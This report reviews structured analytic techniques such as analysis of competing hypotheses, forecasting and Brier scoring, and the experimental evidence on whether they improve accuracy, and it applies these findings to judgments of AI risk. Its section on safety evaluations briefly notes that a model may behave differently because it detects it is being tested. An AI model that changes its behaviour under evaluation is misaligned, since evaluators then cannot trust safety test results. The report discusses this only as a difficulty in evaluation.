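# What the record of structured analytic techniques implies for judging AI risk

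## The techniques, the forecasting methods and the AI judgments in question

Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures meant to expose an analyst's reasoning and reduce bias. Intelligence agencies, especially in the United States, teach many of them, although experiments have not clearly shown that they make judgments more accurate. Three of the best known are the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the key assumptions check and the premortem. In ACH, analysts rate how consistent each item of evidence is with every hypothesis and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In a key assumptions check, they list the assumptions behind a judgment and assess how well each is supported. In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. Forecasting researchers instead collect numerical probabilities from many people, combine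 them, and score them once the outcomes are known.

People who judge AI risk could use either structured analytic techniques or forecasting methods. Like intelligence analysts, they work from incomplete and ambiguous evidence, often with a favoured answer already in mind. But most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from intelligence analysis and psychology, so applying it to AI usually requires inference.

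### Why the agencies adopted the techniques

The rationale comes largely from Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who read the research in cognitive psychology and explained it for working analysts. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) compared cognitive biases to optical illusions, which remain compelling even to someone who knows about them. If that is right, telling analysts to keep an open mind will do little, and they need a procedure for working through the problem on paper. Heuer argued that most people cannot keep several hypotheses in working memory and check every report against each one, so they settle on the answer that looks likeliest and ask whether the evidence fits it. Usually it does, because much of the same evidence fits the rival answers too. This is a common form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, weigh or interpret evidence in favour of what one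 already believes.

Some managers had reached a similar diagnosis. In the introduction to Heuer's book, Jack Davis, a long-serving CIA analyst, recounts that Douglas MacEachin, who took over the CIA's analysis in 1993, spent weekends reading papers the agency had already published. MacEachin judged that about a third of the papers meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument behind their conclusions, and that another third had a flawed one.

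The inquiries into the attacks of September 11, 2001 focused mainly on relations between the CIA and the FBI and on how the FBI did its work, though analysis was also at issue. Analysts took the blame directly over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. A RAND study of analytic tradecraft quotes the official commission's finding that they were "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions".

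The U.S. Congress had already legislated by the time that commission reported in 2005. The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* gave the new Director of National Intelligence 180 days to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carried out "alternative analysis", or red-team analysis, where appropriate. It also set up regular reviews of finished reports to check, among other things, whether they expressed uncertainty properly and separated the underlying intelligence from the analysts' assumptions. The act's sections on analysis name red-team analysis, which usually counts as a structured technique, but not ACH, the key assumptions check or the premortem, though some later accounts describe the act as a mandate for structured techniques.

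The agencies added their own training courses and handbooks. In *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) called its selection of techniques the "best first line of defense" against common biases. The primer also said that the more techniques analysts used, the more confidence they would have in their assessments, but greater confidence is good only if accuracy rises with it. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, reported that the DIA was training every new analyst in four techniques and that Marine Corps intelligence had developed a set of 28 models and techniques for the battlefield. Yet in interviews in 2014 they found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. The agencies were relying on what Heuer and a later co-author, Randolph Pherson,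 called face validity, which a technique has if it is designed to counter a known weakness in human thinking and appears to do so.

### How the three techniques work

ACH is the most elaborate. Heuer devised it for a set of particularly difficult intelligence problems and laid it out in eight steps:

1. Identify the hypotheses. A group of people with different backgrounds puts forward every possibility before anyone judges how likely it is. A hypothesis with no evidence behind it stays on the list until there is evidence against it.
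2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each. Assumptions belong on this list, and so does the absence of things one would expect to see if a hypothesis were true.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Work along the rows, marking each item as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword, merge or add hypotheses, and move items that fail to discriminate between them to a separate record.
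5. Work down the columns, trying to refute each hypothesis. The one with the fewest marks against it is provisionally the most likely.
6. Ask what would happen to the conclusion if the few decisive items were wrong, misleading or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
8. Name in advance the observations that would signal a change of course.

The third step differs most from ordinary habit, because the analyst must ask how well an item of evidence separates the hypotheses, which Heuer calls its diagnosticity. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, since so many illnesses cause one. Heuer illustrates the step with invented evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement fits every hypothesis, so it has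 no diagnostic value. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents have some, because they would be more likely if Iraq were planning to retaliate.

Heuer also allowed for numbers in the cells, each giving the probability of seeing that item of evidence if the hypothesis were true. Dividing one number by another in the same row gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If the broadcasts had a 60% chance of occurring before retaliation and a 20% chance otherwise, the ratio would be three. The basic version uses pluses and minuses instead. Heuer warned that counting them gives only a rough ranking, and that the analyst must make the decision rather than leave it to the matrix.

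A key assumptions check is much shorter. According to *Key Assumptions Check*, an online guide, it is most useful at the start of a project but can also help before a group finalises a judgment. The group writes out its current argument where everyone can see it, lists every premise, stated or not, that must be true for the argument to hold, and challenges each one. In the version that the IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* credits to Beebe and Pherson (2015), the group includes outsiders, grades each assumption as supported, uncertain or unsupported, and revises the list to match. A check of the argument about Iraq before the war should have listed and graded the belief about Saddam's intentions.

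At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Learning from the Science of Cognition and Perception for Decision Making* (2018), Gary Klein, the psychologist who devised the premortem, criticised the practice of listing assumptions. He said that no data supported the idea that analysts could find their errors this way, and that some mistaken assumptions are unconscious and so very hard to list.

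Klein's own technique comes from project management. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein 2007) describes five steps. The team hears a briefing on the plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including the impolitic ones. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one new reason each until all the reasons have been recorded. Afterwards the manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service handout condensed from a 2003 book by Klein, has a further step, in which the team returns to the list every three or four months.

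A premortem differs from an ordinary critique because the team is told that the plan has already failed. People then explain why it failed instead of discussing whether it might, an idea Klein took from a 1989 experiment on imagining that an event has already occurred. The purpose is partly social, since a dissenter who would look disloyal in a planning meeting is now just doing the exercise. Klein describes a project to supply algorithms to military planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

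### Pooling, calibrating and scoring probabilities

Unlike the three techniques, which don't have to produce a number, scored forecasting requires people to give probabilities on questions with fixed resolution rules, and someone grades them afterwards. The largest trial in intelligence work was a set of four tournaments that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence community, ran between 2011 and 2015. Five research teams elicited forecasts on the same questions. Barbara Mellers's team studied more than a million forecasts from thousands of people. She told the National Academies workshop that analysts' usual phrases, such as "we assess" or "high confidence", cannot be scored for accuracy, and that without a score analysts can hardly learn to do better. Her team selected the 2% of its forecasters with the most accurate records and called them superforecasters.

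IARPA graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. For N questions, with p the probability given and o the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not):

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Suppose a forecaster gives 80%, 30% and 60% to three events, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average is about 0.16. Lower scores are better: answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and being certain and wrong every time scores 1. Mellers described a version that runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", so its scores on yes-or-no questions are exactly double these.

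Calibration, a narrower measure, is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely do happen. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. If ten events occur across 100 questions, a forecaster who says 10% every time, repeating the base rate (how common the event is before any case-specific evidence), has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.09. A forecaster who gives 50% to 20 questions, ten of which come true, and zero to the rest also has perfect calibration, but a better score of 0.05.

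Calibration feedback shows people how their past probability estimates compared with what happened, so that they can adjust. Experts seem to need it. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) attributes overconfidence to poorly structured tasks, to hindsight, which leads people to exaggerate what they knew beforehand, and to forecasts so vague that forecasters can give themselves the benefit of the doubt. Forecasters who write down a probability for a precisely worded question have much less room to exaggerate what they knew or to interpret their forecasts generously.

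Aggregation combines several people's probabilities into one. The simplest way is to average them. A prediction market combines them through trading. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 70 cents represents a 70% chance. The National Research Council recommended that the intelligence agencies test such markets systematically.

Analysts can use structured analytic techniques and forecasting methods together. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to the established techniques. RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have since combined the two in a five-step method, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, and applied it to how AI would change once agents had shipped as desktop products.

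### Three kinds of AI judgment

How much these techniques and forecasting methods can help with AI depends on whether and when anyone finds out who was right, and that varies a good deal between the judgments people want to make.

A risk assessment estimates how likely a system is to cause serious harm. Feedback is poorest for this kind of judgment. If one assessor puts the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years at 5%, another puts it at 0.1%, and no catastrophe happens, both earn excellent Brier scores (0.0025 and 0.000001). The first assessor gave that outcome a 95% probability and the second gave it 99.9%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, so it is very weak evidence for the second assessor's view. If a catastrophe did happen, the scores would come too late to be of use. Smaller harms, such as frauds and security breaches, are frequent enough to count within months, but how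 much they reveal about severe harms is itself a matter of judgment.

Safety evaluations test an AI model for abilities and tendencies that bear on harm. Results can arrive within hours, but judging what the behaviour shows is difficult. A model that fails to produce working malicious code in a test may lack the skill, may have the skill but have learned to refuse, or may be responding to signs that it is in a test. Researchers can often distinguish some of these explanations with a further experiment within days or weeks, and public use brings more evidence over the following months. For some interpretations, researchers never get a clean check, for instance when the developer changes the model or its safeguards before release.

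A timeline judgment estimates when AI will reach a stated capability or effect. In principle it is the easiest of the three to score, since it comes with a date. A question about a benchmark result by next summer resolves next summer, but a question about when AI will be able to do most office work may stay open for many years, and people may then disagree about whether AI can do it. Companies and governments that act on the long-range answer must do so well before anyone can score it.

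### What a method might improve

People who argue over these methods often have different benefits in mind. The most obvious is accuracy, meaning that the judgments turn out right or the probabilities score well.

Coverage is whether the possibilities under consideration include the ones that matter. In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons after the US intelligence community had reported no indication that it would do so in the near term. Heuer argued that ACH would have led analysts to consider the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations. This is weak evidence that ACH works, because Heuer invented the technique and already knew the outcome, but it does show what better coverage would have meant. Widening coverage can also reduce accuracy. If an analyst gives 80% to the correct answer, then considers four more possibilities and drops to 60%, the squared error rises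 from 0.04 to 0.16.

The remaining benefit is how easily others can check the reasoning. A completed ACH matrix leaves what Heuer called an audit trail, so two analysts who disagree can find the cell they rated differently. A forecast of 15% with no reasoning attached can't be checked this way, however good the forecaster's record. In *Structured Intelligence Analysis for the Modern Military*, Gustafson argues that structured techniques are valuable mainly because they make reasoning transparent and defensible, even if the gains in accuracy are modest. Gustafson adds that a traceable record lets reviewers give analysts feedback, which might improve later judgments. That is plausible, but it depends on someone reviewing the record, and reasoning that is easy to follow can still be wrong.

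Heuer claimed that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) improves the odds of reaching the right answer, gives the alternatives a fairer hearing, and leaves an audit trail. Evidence for one of these benefits is not evidence for the others. This matters in practice for AI. Short-range timeline forecasts will be scored soon enough to test whether a method made them more accurate, but for estimates of catastrophic risk, wider coverage of the alternatives and easier checking may be the only improvements anyone can observe in time to act on them.

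## The case that competing-hypotheses analysis does not improve accuracy

Heuer called ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter that sets out its eight steps, but there was little proof. Five years later, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) knew of only one experiment that had tested the technique. In that experiment, by Folker (1999), ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one problem correctly but not another.

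Researchers have run several more experiments since then, and some have become openly sceptical, including the Canadian defence scientist David Mandel, the psychologists Mandeep Dhami and Philip Tetlock, and Christopher Karvetski, John Wilcox and Welton Chang. They argue that ACH's scoring rule is inconsistent with probability theory, and that people who use ACH have not been more accurate than people who work as they please. The mathematical argument is hard to answer. The experiments mostly support the sceptics too, but they are too small and artificial to settle whether ACH improves accuracy.

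### What the scoring rule leaves out

Analysts who use the current version of ACH rate how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral or irrelevant) to 2 (highly consistent). They then add up the negative ratings and disregard the rest. Suppose hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five items, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A's total is −2 and B's is −1, so B counts as more likely, even though four of the five items are highly consistent with A and only one is even somewhat consistent with B.

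Heuer wanted analysts to try to refute their hypotheses, a principle that the philosopher Karl Popper had proposed for science. Popper was concerned with universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan disproves but no number of white swans can prove. Mandel objects that intelligence analysts seldom deal in universal claims. They ask particular questions, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and hardly any single report could rule that out. If evidence against a hypothesis only makes it less likely, evidence for it can likewise make it more likely, so an analyst who ignores supporting evidence wastes information.

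Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, uses both kinds. For two hypotheses and independent items of evidence, it comes to this:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio of item 1 × likelihood ratio of item 2 × …

To apply it to A and B, an analyst needs probabilities instead of ratings. Suppose each of the four items that fit A had an 80% chance of turning up if A were true. If B were true, three of them had a 50% chance and the fourth, which fits B slightly, had a 60% chance. The last item, which counts against both, had a 10% chance under A and a 30% chance under B. The likelihood ratios are then 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.33 and 0.33, which multiply to about 1.8. If the two hypotheses were equally likely initially, A has a probability of about 65%, although the scoring rule favours B.

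If the last item had only a 2% chance under A, Bayes' theorem would also favour B, and the two methods would agree. But an analyst might reasonably enter −2 in either case, so the total would be the same.

ACH leaves out how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence. If one hypothesis describes something common and another something rare, the matrix has no place to record this, and the instructions don't explain how to account for it. Heuer's optional version, which puts probabilities in the cells, would supply the likelihood ratios but not the base rates.

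The ratings are also poorly defined. The instructions never define "consistent", so one analyst may take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and a third a feeling that the two go together. Even analysts who agree about the evidence can rank the hypotheses differently. For example, three analysts might agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and that three other items count more strongly against hypothesis B. Each gives A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. The first analyst uses −2 freely and gives it to all three items against B, for a total of −6, and so prefers A. The second gives −2 to two of the three and −1 to the other, for a total of −5 and a tie. The third keeps −2 for extreme cases and gives all three −1, for a total of −3, and so prefers B.

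Some official guidance departs from the rule entirely. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that analysts who follow the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook score how likely each item would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. This method, which an analyst following the handbook would believe was ACH, brings supporting evidence back in, though Bayes' theorem multiplies likelihoods rather than adding them.

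### Fifty analysts and four tribes

A scoring rule that is wrong in theory can still help in practice if analysts would otherwise use a worse method. The best-known test of this involved 50 analysts attending a training course at a UK intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to take a half-day ACH class and then use the technique in the experiment. The other half could work however they liked and took the class afterwards.

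The analysts had to estimate the probability that a man belonged to each of four tribes in a fictional region. In the scenario, their government had chosen him at random, captured him and questioned him under a truth serum, so the analysts could take his answers as accurate. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 attributes was in each tribe. For example, 10% of the Acanda were under 40, compared with 90% of the Conda. The man had six of the attributes and lacked the other six.

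Bayes' theorem gives a correct answer to this problem if the attributes are independent within each tribe, as the researchers assumed. The table shows that answer, the answer an analyst would get by ignoring the base rates, and one way of scoring the problem with ACH. The ACH column is based on an assumed rating of −2 where the man's answer had a 10% chance in that tribe, −1 where it had a 25% chance, and no negative rating where it had a chance of 40% or more.

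| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the attributes alone | Probability with base rates | ACH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% | −7 |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% | −7 |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% | −7 |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% | −7 |

The attributes alone slightly favour the Acanda over the Conda. But there are six Conda for every Acanda, and allowing for this makes the Conda the most likely tribe and the Acanda the least likely. Scored in this way, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) cannot separate the tribes at all. Similarly, in the experiment, 20 of the 25 ACH users had at least two tribes tied, compared with 3 of the 16 untrained analysts who wrote conclusions about all four.

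The team reported the results in two articles, one about the probabilities the analysts gave and one, by Dhami and colleagues, about their written working. Both articles describe the same 50 people, so they amount to one experiment. The main results were these:

| Measure | ACH | No set technique | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.26 | 0.21 | .14 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 | .13 |
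| Chose the correct tribe as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 | .85 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 | .002 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | .68 | .17 | below .001 |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on a few items or assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 | below .001 |
| Final conclusion matched the analyst's own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 | .007 |

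Mean absolute error is the average gap between the probabilities an analyst gave and the correct ones, so lower is better. Random answers would have scored 0.33. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if ACH had no effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below .05.

The ACH users were somewhat less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the difference came from their giving every tribe too high a probability, an average of 44% each. When the researchers rescaled each analyst's figures to add up to 1, the gap in error between the groups shrank to 0.01. ACH users were also no better or worse at ranking the tribes. The average correlation between their ranking and the correct one was .29, against .24 for the others, and both are poor.

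The clearest harm is the neglect of base rates. All the analysts were given the population figures, and about half the untrained ones used them, but almost none of the ACH users did. ACH has no step for base rates, so this result is expected, and it is the best experimental support for the theoretical objection. However, it did not give the untrained group much of an advantage. Only a third of them chose the correct tribe, so using a base rate was evidently not enough without combining it correctly with 12 other numbers.

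ACH did help people judge which evidence was useful, which is the skill Heuer meant the row-by-row comparison to teach. ACH users' ratings tracked how much each attribute helped to identify the tribe, while untrained analysts' ratings barely did. Yet ACH users who rated the evidence well were hardly more accurate than those who rated it badly (the correlation between rating quality and error was −.10), whereas in the untrained group better ratings went with smaller errors (−.42). The researchers suggest that ACH teaches people to compare hypotheses one item at a time but gives them only a crude total for combining the items. They call this explanation speculative, and there may be no difference to explain, because with about 25 people in each group the two correlations are not reliably different.

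Sceptics also cannot attribute most of the ACH group's errors to faults in the scoring rule, which says to count only inconsistent evidence. Just 5 of the 25 ACH users followed it, and 19 combined the evidence for and against. The experiment tested half a day's training in ACH rather than correct use of the rule. Analysts may be unwilling to use ACH at all. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which army intelligence officers resisted using it even after training and repeated instructions.

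Fourteen members of the untrained group drew an ACH-style matrix of their own accord. That makes the comparison less stark than structure against no structure, and it probably made any benefit of ACH harder to detect. It also undermines a common defence of the technique, which assumes that analysts who don't use a structured technique must be relying on flawed intuition, and that an imperfect technique is better than nothing. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) call the first assumption certainly wrong and the second probably wrong. The UK results clearly support them on the first.

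### Vaguer evidence and a Bayesian rival

Defenders of ACH object that the tribes puzzle was an unfair test, partly because real evidence seldom comes as exact percentages. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used material closer to what analysts see. Its 227 participants, Canadian graduates from an online panel, played analysts deciding whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases contained a background check, which made one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants, graded for reliability and credibility on the scale NATO uses.

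Before seeing any cases, participants stated what probability each phrase or grade conveyed to them. The researchers could then use Bayes' theorem to calculate what each person should conclude, given those probabilities. For example, a participant might take "likely" to mean 75% and think one informant has a 55% chance of being right and the other 95%. If the background check and the less reliable informant point to a street artist, and the more reliable informant points to a gang member, the odds on a gang member are (25/75) × (45/55) × (95/5), or about 5.2 to 1, a probability of 84%.

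This design tests coherence, meaning whether a person's judgments fit together and obey the rules of probability. It cannot test accuracy, because the case of the sprayed wall is invented and has no known culprit to check the judgments against. People with more coherent judgments tend to forecast more accurately, so the results are still some evidence about accuracy.

ACH made no significant difference to most of the measures. Across both groups, participants recommended the answer they had rated more probable about 74% of the time. They agreed with the Bayesian calculation about which answer was more likely in 65% of cases, and their probabilities differed from the Bayesian ones by an average of 31 percentage points. In both groups, the probabilities participants gave the two answers added up to more than 1.

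ACH users did slightly worse on one measure, consistency. The six cases formed three pairs, each with the same evidence but with the two answers swapped, so a consistent person would give matching probabilities within a pair. ACH users were off by 22 points on average and the others by 18 (p = .051). Chang, Tetlock and their co-authors say that a technique with many loosely defined steps may add this kind of inconsistency, and they call the intelligence agencies' failure to consider that possibility "noise neglect".

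The ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If a participant thinks an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, the informant's claim should affect both hypotheses equally. In their matrices, participants still rated such claims as favouring the hypothesis mentioned, about a third as strongly as claims they considered certain. People without a matrix may well make the same mistake, but the study could not measure whether they did.

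*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a possible replacement, a "factorized" version of Bayes' theorem that breaks the calculation into parts. Neither method improved accuracy, and ACH made people's probabilities less coherent. Neither method helped people deal with overlapping evidence. Two reports that always agree because they carry the same information should count once. Karvetski and Mandel recount that ACH users in this experiment treated them as two separate items, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

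The failure of the Bayesian method is a problem for the sceptics' theoretical argument. If ACH's arithmetic were the main obstacle, a method with better arithmetic should have produced better answers. People also seem to struggle to supply sensible inputs, which no scoring rule can correct.

Training can help with some of this. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts sets of probability problems before and after a short lesson in how to lay out the numbers. After the lesson, the share who always chose the category they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%, and the analysts' probability estimates moved closer to those given by Bayes' theorem. But the second set of problems came straight after the lesson and resembled the first, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasts or whether it extends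 to messier evidence.

### Tests of whether ACH reduces bias

Heuer designed ACH largely to counter confirmation bias, so it might reduce that bias even where accuracy is hard to measure. The evidence on bias is more mixed, and the most favourable result comes from one of the smallest experiments.

Cheikes and colleagues asked 24 employees of a research company to judge what caused the explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. (Later researchers usually cite the study under the name of Paul Lehner, first author of the 2008 journal version.) The participants considered three explanations: a crew member had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or someone had planted a device. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. The researchers had arranged the items so that friction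 looked weakest at first and strongest by the end. Twelve participants filled in an ACH matrix as they read, and the other twelve did so only after they had finished.

Participants gave more weight to evidence that agreed with what they already believed, although their beliefs did not affect whether they thought an item supported or contradicted an explanation. ACH reduced this bias, but only among participants who had never worked as analysts. The experienced analysts had shown less of it to begin with. ACH also did not appear to make anyone more willing to switch explanations.

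This is only weak evidence that ACH can help novices, because splitting 24 people by both technique and experience leaves about six in each group. The experiment also can't show whether ACH made anyone more accurate, since nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion.

Later experiments have not reproduced the benefit. Martha Whitesmith tested ACH on an intelligence scenario. According to Karvetski and Mandel, she found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrives.

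*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Enide Maegherman and colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 191 law students. The students read about a suspect who seemed guilty and could then ask for more evidence. One group learned ACH, while the other received only information about cognitive bias. Both groups asked more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him, gave the exonerating evidence more importance, and lowered their estimates of his guilt, so there was little bias for ACH to remove. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix, and on average the group rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100.

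The most recent test concerns expert witnesses, who may lean towards the side that hired them. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess an ambiguous accusation of child sexual abuse. All had passed a test of their knowledge of such assessments. Participants were randomly assigned to receive instructions from the defence, from a lawyer for the alleged victim, or from the court. About half then worked through an ACH matrix with three hypotheses: the account was true, a deliberate lie, or the product of suggestion. The rest followed normal German practice.

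Participants working for the defence chose more evidence that undermined the accusation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did, which is the bias the researchers were looking for. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not significantly reduce it. On a scale from −1 (all the chosen evidence favours the defence) to 1 (all of it favours the accusation), participants working for the defence averaged −0.94 with ACH and −0.80 without it. Their choices were more one-sided with ACH, but the difference was not statistically significant. ACH also had no significant effect on how credible participants found the accusation, but the side that hired them had no significant effect on this either, so there was no clear bias for ACH to reduce.

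The control group followed normal practice, which already included much of what ACH prescribes, because German courts have required these experts since 1999 to consider alternative hypotheses and try to reject them. The experiment therefore shows that adding a matrix to this habit had no detectable benefit, not that considering rival explanations is useless. Otzipka and Volbert write that it would be premature to reject ACH outright, although their earlier test, published in 2025, also found no improvement in how people searched for evidence or recognised the useful items.

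### Whether the matrix is the right way round

The layout of the evidence table may be part of the problem. In the main experiment of their 2024 paper, Dhami and colleagues gave 161 university staff and students a finished table of 12 evidence items and two hypotheses, with each item already marked as consistent or inconsistent. They designed the problem so that anyone who looked only at supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, and anyone who took account of the evidence against would choose B.

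When the hypotheses were in columns, as in ACH, 62% of participants chose A, compared with 67% when the same information appeared in paragraphs and 39% when the hypotheses were in rows. The researchers suggest that rows put less burden on memory because people can read all the evidence about one hypothesis before moving to the next. All three layouts did equally well on another measure, with about three-quarters of participants changing their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed.

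The participants did not carry out the steps of ACH, so this result is evidence about its matrix, not the whole technique. The result also directly contradicts Heuer's instruction to work across the hypotheses one item of evidence at a time. In the UK experiment, working that way was associated with better judgments of which evidence was useful. One layout may be better for weighing the evidence and the other for drawing the conclusion, but nobody seems to have tested this.

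In a second study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked on similar problems in the ordinary ACH layout. Two-thirds balanced the evidence for and against. Only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, which was how the researchers defined confirmation bias. Another 15%, or nine people, relied only on the evidence against, as the ACH rule requires. Just three of those nine changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, while nearly all of those who balanced the evidence did. Nine people are too few to say much about the rule, but the results from the whole sample suggest that ACH may be designed to correct a bias that many analysts don't have.

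### No clear benefit is not the same as no benefit

A critical review that Mandel co-wrote in 2024 found seven articles describing six experiments on ACH. Two of the articles were about the UK analysts. The reviewers concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgments and may even harm it, though some parts of the technique might help. They advised intelligence organisations against making analysts learn or use ACH.

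Mandel worked on three of those six experiments, so the review is not fully independent of the research it covers. But Whitesmith and Maegherman's team each reached similar results independently, as did Otzipka and Volbert two years after the review appeared. Several smaller studies provide little evidence either way. In one, all nine teams of students used ACH, so there was no comparison group. In another, 27 junior engineers used either ACH or techniques that serve a different purpose.

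In the UK study, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in error (roughly the range of true differences that fit the data) runs from 0.02 in ACH's favour to 0.11 against it. An improvement of 0.02 would be about a tenth of the untrained group's error. So that amount of ACH training is unlikely to make probabilities much more accurate on that task.

The results are much less conclusive on the simpler question of whether participants picked the right tribe. ACH users did so 36% of the time and the others 33%. With so few people, the interval for the difference runs from about 24 percentage points worse to about 29 points better. The experiment therefore can't exclude a gain that an agency would be delighted with or a loss that would make it want to drop the technique.

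The other studies also vary in their power to detect an effect. If ACH shifted a score by half a standard deviation, which psychologists call a medium-sized effect, an experiment with 25 people in each group would detect it only about 40% of the time, and one with 12 in each group about 20% of the time. Otzipka and Volbert planned for at least 206 participants but could not find enough qualified people, so they settled for a sample with an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The online study by Karvetski and Mandel would almost certainly have detected one. Its results are therefore the most statistically informative of these studies, but they concern coherence, and the participants were members of the public who had read a one-slide introduction to ACH.

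The experiments make it unlikely that ACH improves accuracy by much, at least after brief training, because some of them would probably have detected a large improvement. A small improvement remains possible, and so does a small harm. Nobody has shown that ACH is useless, but the burden of proof is not on the sceptics. Agencies spend money and their analysts' time on the technique because Heuer claimed that it improves the odds of a correct answer, so it is up to them to produce the evidence, and in more than 25 years they have not done so.

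None of the participants in these experiments judged questions about AI, so the findings may not carry over to it. People who assess AI systems might neglect base rates as the UK analysts did, but for many questions about AI nobody has a reliable base rate. The faults in the scoring rule do carry over, because the arithmetic is the same whether the hypotheses concern tribes or the reasons a model failed a safety test.

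## The case that the techniques serve other purposes

Defenders of structured techniques have two replies to the experiments on ACH. The first is that the experiments were a poor test because the researchers removed most of the difficulties ACH was designed for. The second is that accuracy was never the only aim, since the techniques also help analysts consider more possibilities, show their reasoning so that others can check it, and disagree more easily with a colleague or a boss. The first reply weakens the evidence against ACH but offers little evidence for it. Some evidence supports the second, though most of it concerns scenarios, brainstorming and premortems rather than ACH.

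### Whether the experiments were a fair test

Heuer and Pherson wanted people to test the techniques. They presented their textbook, parts of which appear in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), as a manual for testing the techniques as well as using them. A reviewer in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* noted that one chapter covers how to judge whether the techniques make analysis more effective. But according to Artner and colleagues, Heuer observed in 2009 that no part of the US intelligence community had the mandate or the resources to test them systematically.

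Defenders can object to the UK experiment with four invented tribes on several grounds, some much better than others. They can say that the researchers supplied all the hypotheses and exact percentages, and that the participants were mostly new analysts who had half a day's training and worked alone.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, concede that analysts seldom meet such a neat problem. But they argue that real problems are harder, with unclear hypotheses and evidence of varying quality, and they see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. This is a good answer for combining the evidence, the part of ACH that the experiment tested. It is less persuasive for the rest of ACH, because listing hypotheses and evidence might help when there are too many to remember, even if it is unnecessary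 when there are only a few.

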